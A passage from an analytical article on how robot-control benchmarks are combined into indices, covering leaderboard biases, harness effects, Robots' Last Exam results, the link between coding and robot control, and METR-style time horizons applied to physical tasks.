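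The 80% threshold can exaggerate or hide changes, though, because a policy raises the share by improving from 79% to 81% on a task but not by improving from 10% to 75%.

The success rate is more useful to a household that wants to know how many chores will get done. Log-odds are better for comparing progress near 0% or 100%. For example, going from 98% to 99% halves the failures but adds only one percentage point to the success rate.

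### Mostly arms, tables and objects

A system's rating combines its results from whatever tests it has been given. If most of one system's tests are simulated and most of another's are physical, part of the difference between their ratings may come from the tests rather than the systems' abilities. NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order in RoboLab's simulations as on RoboArena's physical robots, which is some reassurance. Separate trends for simulated and physical tests would still be better than a combined one.

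The benchmarks available to such an index mostly measure manipulation. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* compares three leaderboards and finds that RoboLab and RoboArena consist largely of picking things up and putting them down. An agent could gain hundreds of points on tests like these without getting better at searching a building or remembering where it left something. The index therefore measures progress in controlling robots, and we would need different benchmarks to tell whether exploration and spatial memory have improved at a similar rate.

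The same comparison found no agreement about which policy was best, and a single rating hides such differences. Even within RoboLab, π0.5 ranked second across all tasks, but DreamZero ranked second on complex ones.

Faults in one leaderboard can also affect an index that uses it. In RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of policies, but some teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. The leaderboard now marks policies that have few evaluations.

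An agent's score also depends on its harness. GPT-6 Astra scored from 22.5% to 85.0% on RoboDojo depending on its tools, guidance and practice. By contrast, *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网), reports that a dedicated robot model led RoboDojo's main simulated leaderboard in December with 36.05%, ahead of entries from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Anyone building an index has to choose which of GPT-6 Astra's scores to include, and that choice could easily change the index more than months of progress would.

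Some systems are also linked to the rest by very few benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Sol's rating comes from a single robot benchmark, so anything unusual about that benchmark affects the whole rating.

Playground invites developers to have their models evaluated and benefits from attention to its rankings. Other groups therefore have a reason to repeat the calculation, leaving out one benchmark at a time to see whether the trend holds.

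### Ten tasks for a humanoid, 16 jobs in a workplace

Combined ratings are most useful when the tests they combine cover different levels of difficulty. Artificial Analysis built a range of difficulty into AA-Robotics-Sim, its test with a simulated humanoid robot. For each of ten tasks, a model practices for five episodes and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

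| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Every model walked to its goal in every navigation episode, so this task no longer separates them. The dishwasher and laundry tasks hardly separate them either, because almost no model succeeds. The differences come mainly from tasks of intermediate difficulty, such as chess, pouring water and fitting a part onto a moving cart. As models improve, different tasks on the same list will become the informative ones.

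The walking result also needs careful interpretation because the robot had to reach a goal without moving a package, which is much simpler than searching a building for an object.

Robots' Last Exam is also a simulation, although it focuses on real jobs. Its developers opened it to the public on November 28, 2026. The first round has 16 complete jobs, such as making milk tea or working a checkout, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), an article from the technology section of the Chinese site Sina. The developers rebuilt workplaces from photographs and videos, down to the coffee machine's menus. The model is told what to deliver but not which steps to take.

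The exam has two versions of every job. In one, the model controls a camera and two grippers that float freely. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs this way, Claude Opus 5.5 completed two, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. In the other version, the model has to use a simulated two-armed robot on wheels, whose joints limit its reach, and none of the nine models completed any of the jobs.

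The body makes a large difference, but the scores are imprecise because each model attempted each job only once. Five successes in 16 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 59%, and a model with no successes could still have a true success rate of up to about 21%. Fable's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra could be due to chance, but the top system in an index won't necessarily come first on a new kind of test.

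Scores on parts of the jobs distinguish the models better than scores on complete jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 48.75% of 80 shorter subtasks, each of which starts from a correct intermediate state. In a complete job, each stage starts from the state the model left, so loosely packed coffee or a badly placed cup can ruin a later step. Several other models passed at least a fifth of the subtasks without finishing any job. An index that included only complete jobs would give those models the same score as a model that could do nothing.

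The developers also checked their simulated physics against a real robot. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag, and the same programs ran on a two-armed robot in simulation and in reality. The real robot succeeded in 85.6% of attempts, and each task's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. These results are evidence that the simulation models liquids, contact and soft bags realistically in short tasks. They don't establish how a 16-job score would transfer to a real robot, and the check used a different robot from the one in the exam.

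### Does better coding make a better robot controller?

Since coding agents control robots by writing programs, their robot skills might simply reflect their coding skills. Playground compared 21 language models' index ratings with their average percentile on 13 coding benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.81, so models that code better usually control robots better.

The newest leaders have much higher robot ratings than their coding scores predict. Playground fitted a trend to 13 models released before October 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above that trend, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190. The gaps hardly shrink after also accounting for general intelligence, measured with another index from Artificial Analysis. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stays close to the trend. Its coding percentile was 20 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon's, while its robot rating was only 70 points higher.

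Playground believes that laboratories are now training their models specifically to control robots, but acknowledges that public results can't establish the cause. Better spatial reasoning is another possible cause. Williams notes that people first tried GPT-6 Astra on robots because it was unusually good at 3D modeling. A different harness could also raise a model's robot rating without affecting its coding scores.

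Percentiles may exaggerate the gap, because a model near the top of a ranking can't rise much further, however much its coding improves. GPT-6.2 Astra's average percentile was 86, up from 79 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was also 400 to 550 points above the trend on every coding benchmark that includes it, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual coding test.

Robots' Last Exam suggests that a model also has to choose to use its coding skill. In the complete jobs, 38% of Claude Fable 5.2's tool requests were for programming and handling files, for example to process camera images to see more clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra made no such requests. Instead, it sent movement commands and looked at the results. Fable completed five jobs and Astra completed one. That is too few jobs to establish that programming explains the difference, but an experiment could test this by requiring the same model to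 write programs in one run and forbidding it in another.

### How long a task can a robot do?

Another way to combine tests is to measure tasks by how long they take a person. The AI evaluation organization METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the model for tasks without multiple-choice answers is

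Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When METR has only a model's overall score, it assumes β is 0.6. A model with a ten-minute horizon would then complete 65% of five-minute tasks, 50% of ten-minute tasks and 35% of 20-minute tasks.

In 2025, horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

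This comparison contains very little evidence about robots. Its only robot-arm benchmark, RLBench, appears in the appendix, and the text gives no time horizon or doubling time for it. METR assumed that a person would take as long on the 18 RLBench tasks as the demonstrations supplied with them, but the speed of a simulated arm may be a poor guide to how long a person would take. METR would also like to have success rates for individual RLBench tasks, because they would show whether longer tasks are harder for robots.

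The time a task takes a person doesn't always predict how hard it is for a robot. Threading a needle is quicker than walking across a building, but probably much harder for a robot that has already mastered walking. If short tasks that require precision are harder than long ones that don't, a time horizon loses its meaning.

METR (2026) later gave one figure for physical work, a horizon of only about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making coffee in the real world. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The coffee figure illustrates how much horizons can differ between two domains, but a single figure can't show how fast agents are improving at physical work.

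The robot index's trend could be checked in a similar way to METR's trend for software. METR (2026) updated its tasks and re-estimated the horizons of newer models, and the doubling time since 2019 remained 196 days. This check was partial because the oldest models kept their original estimates.

A time horizon is also different from how long an agent keeps working. In Robots' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about five hours per job on jobs such as making a drink, which takes a trained person minutes. Timing people on those 16 jobs would be a first step toward a time horizon for robot work. The version with a robot body would also need shorter or easier jobs, because researchers can't fit a curve to nine models that all scored zero.
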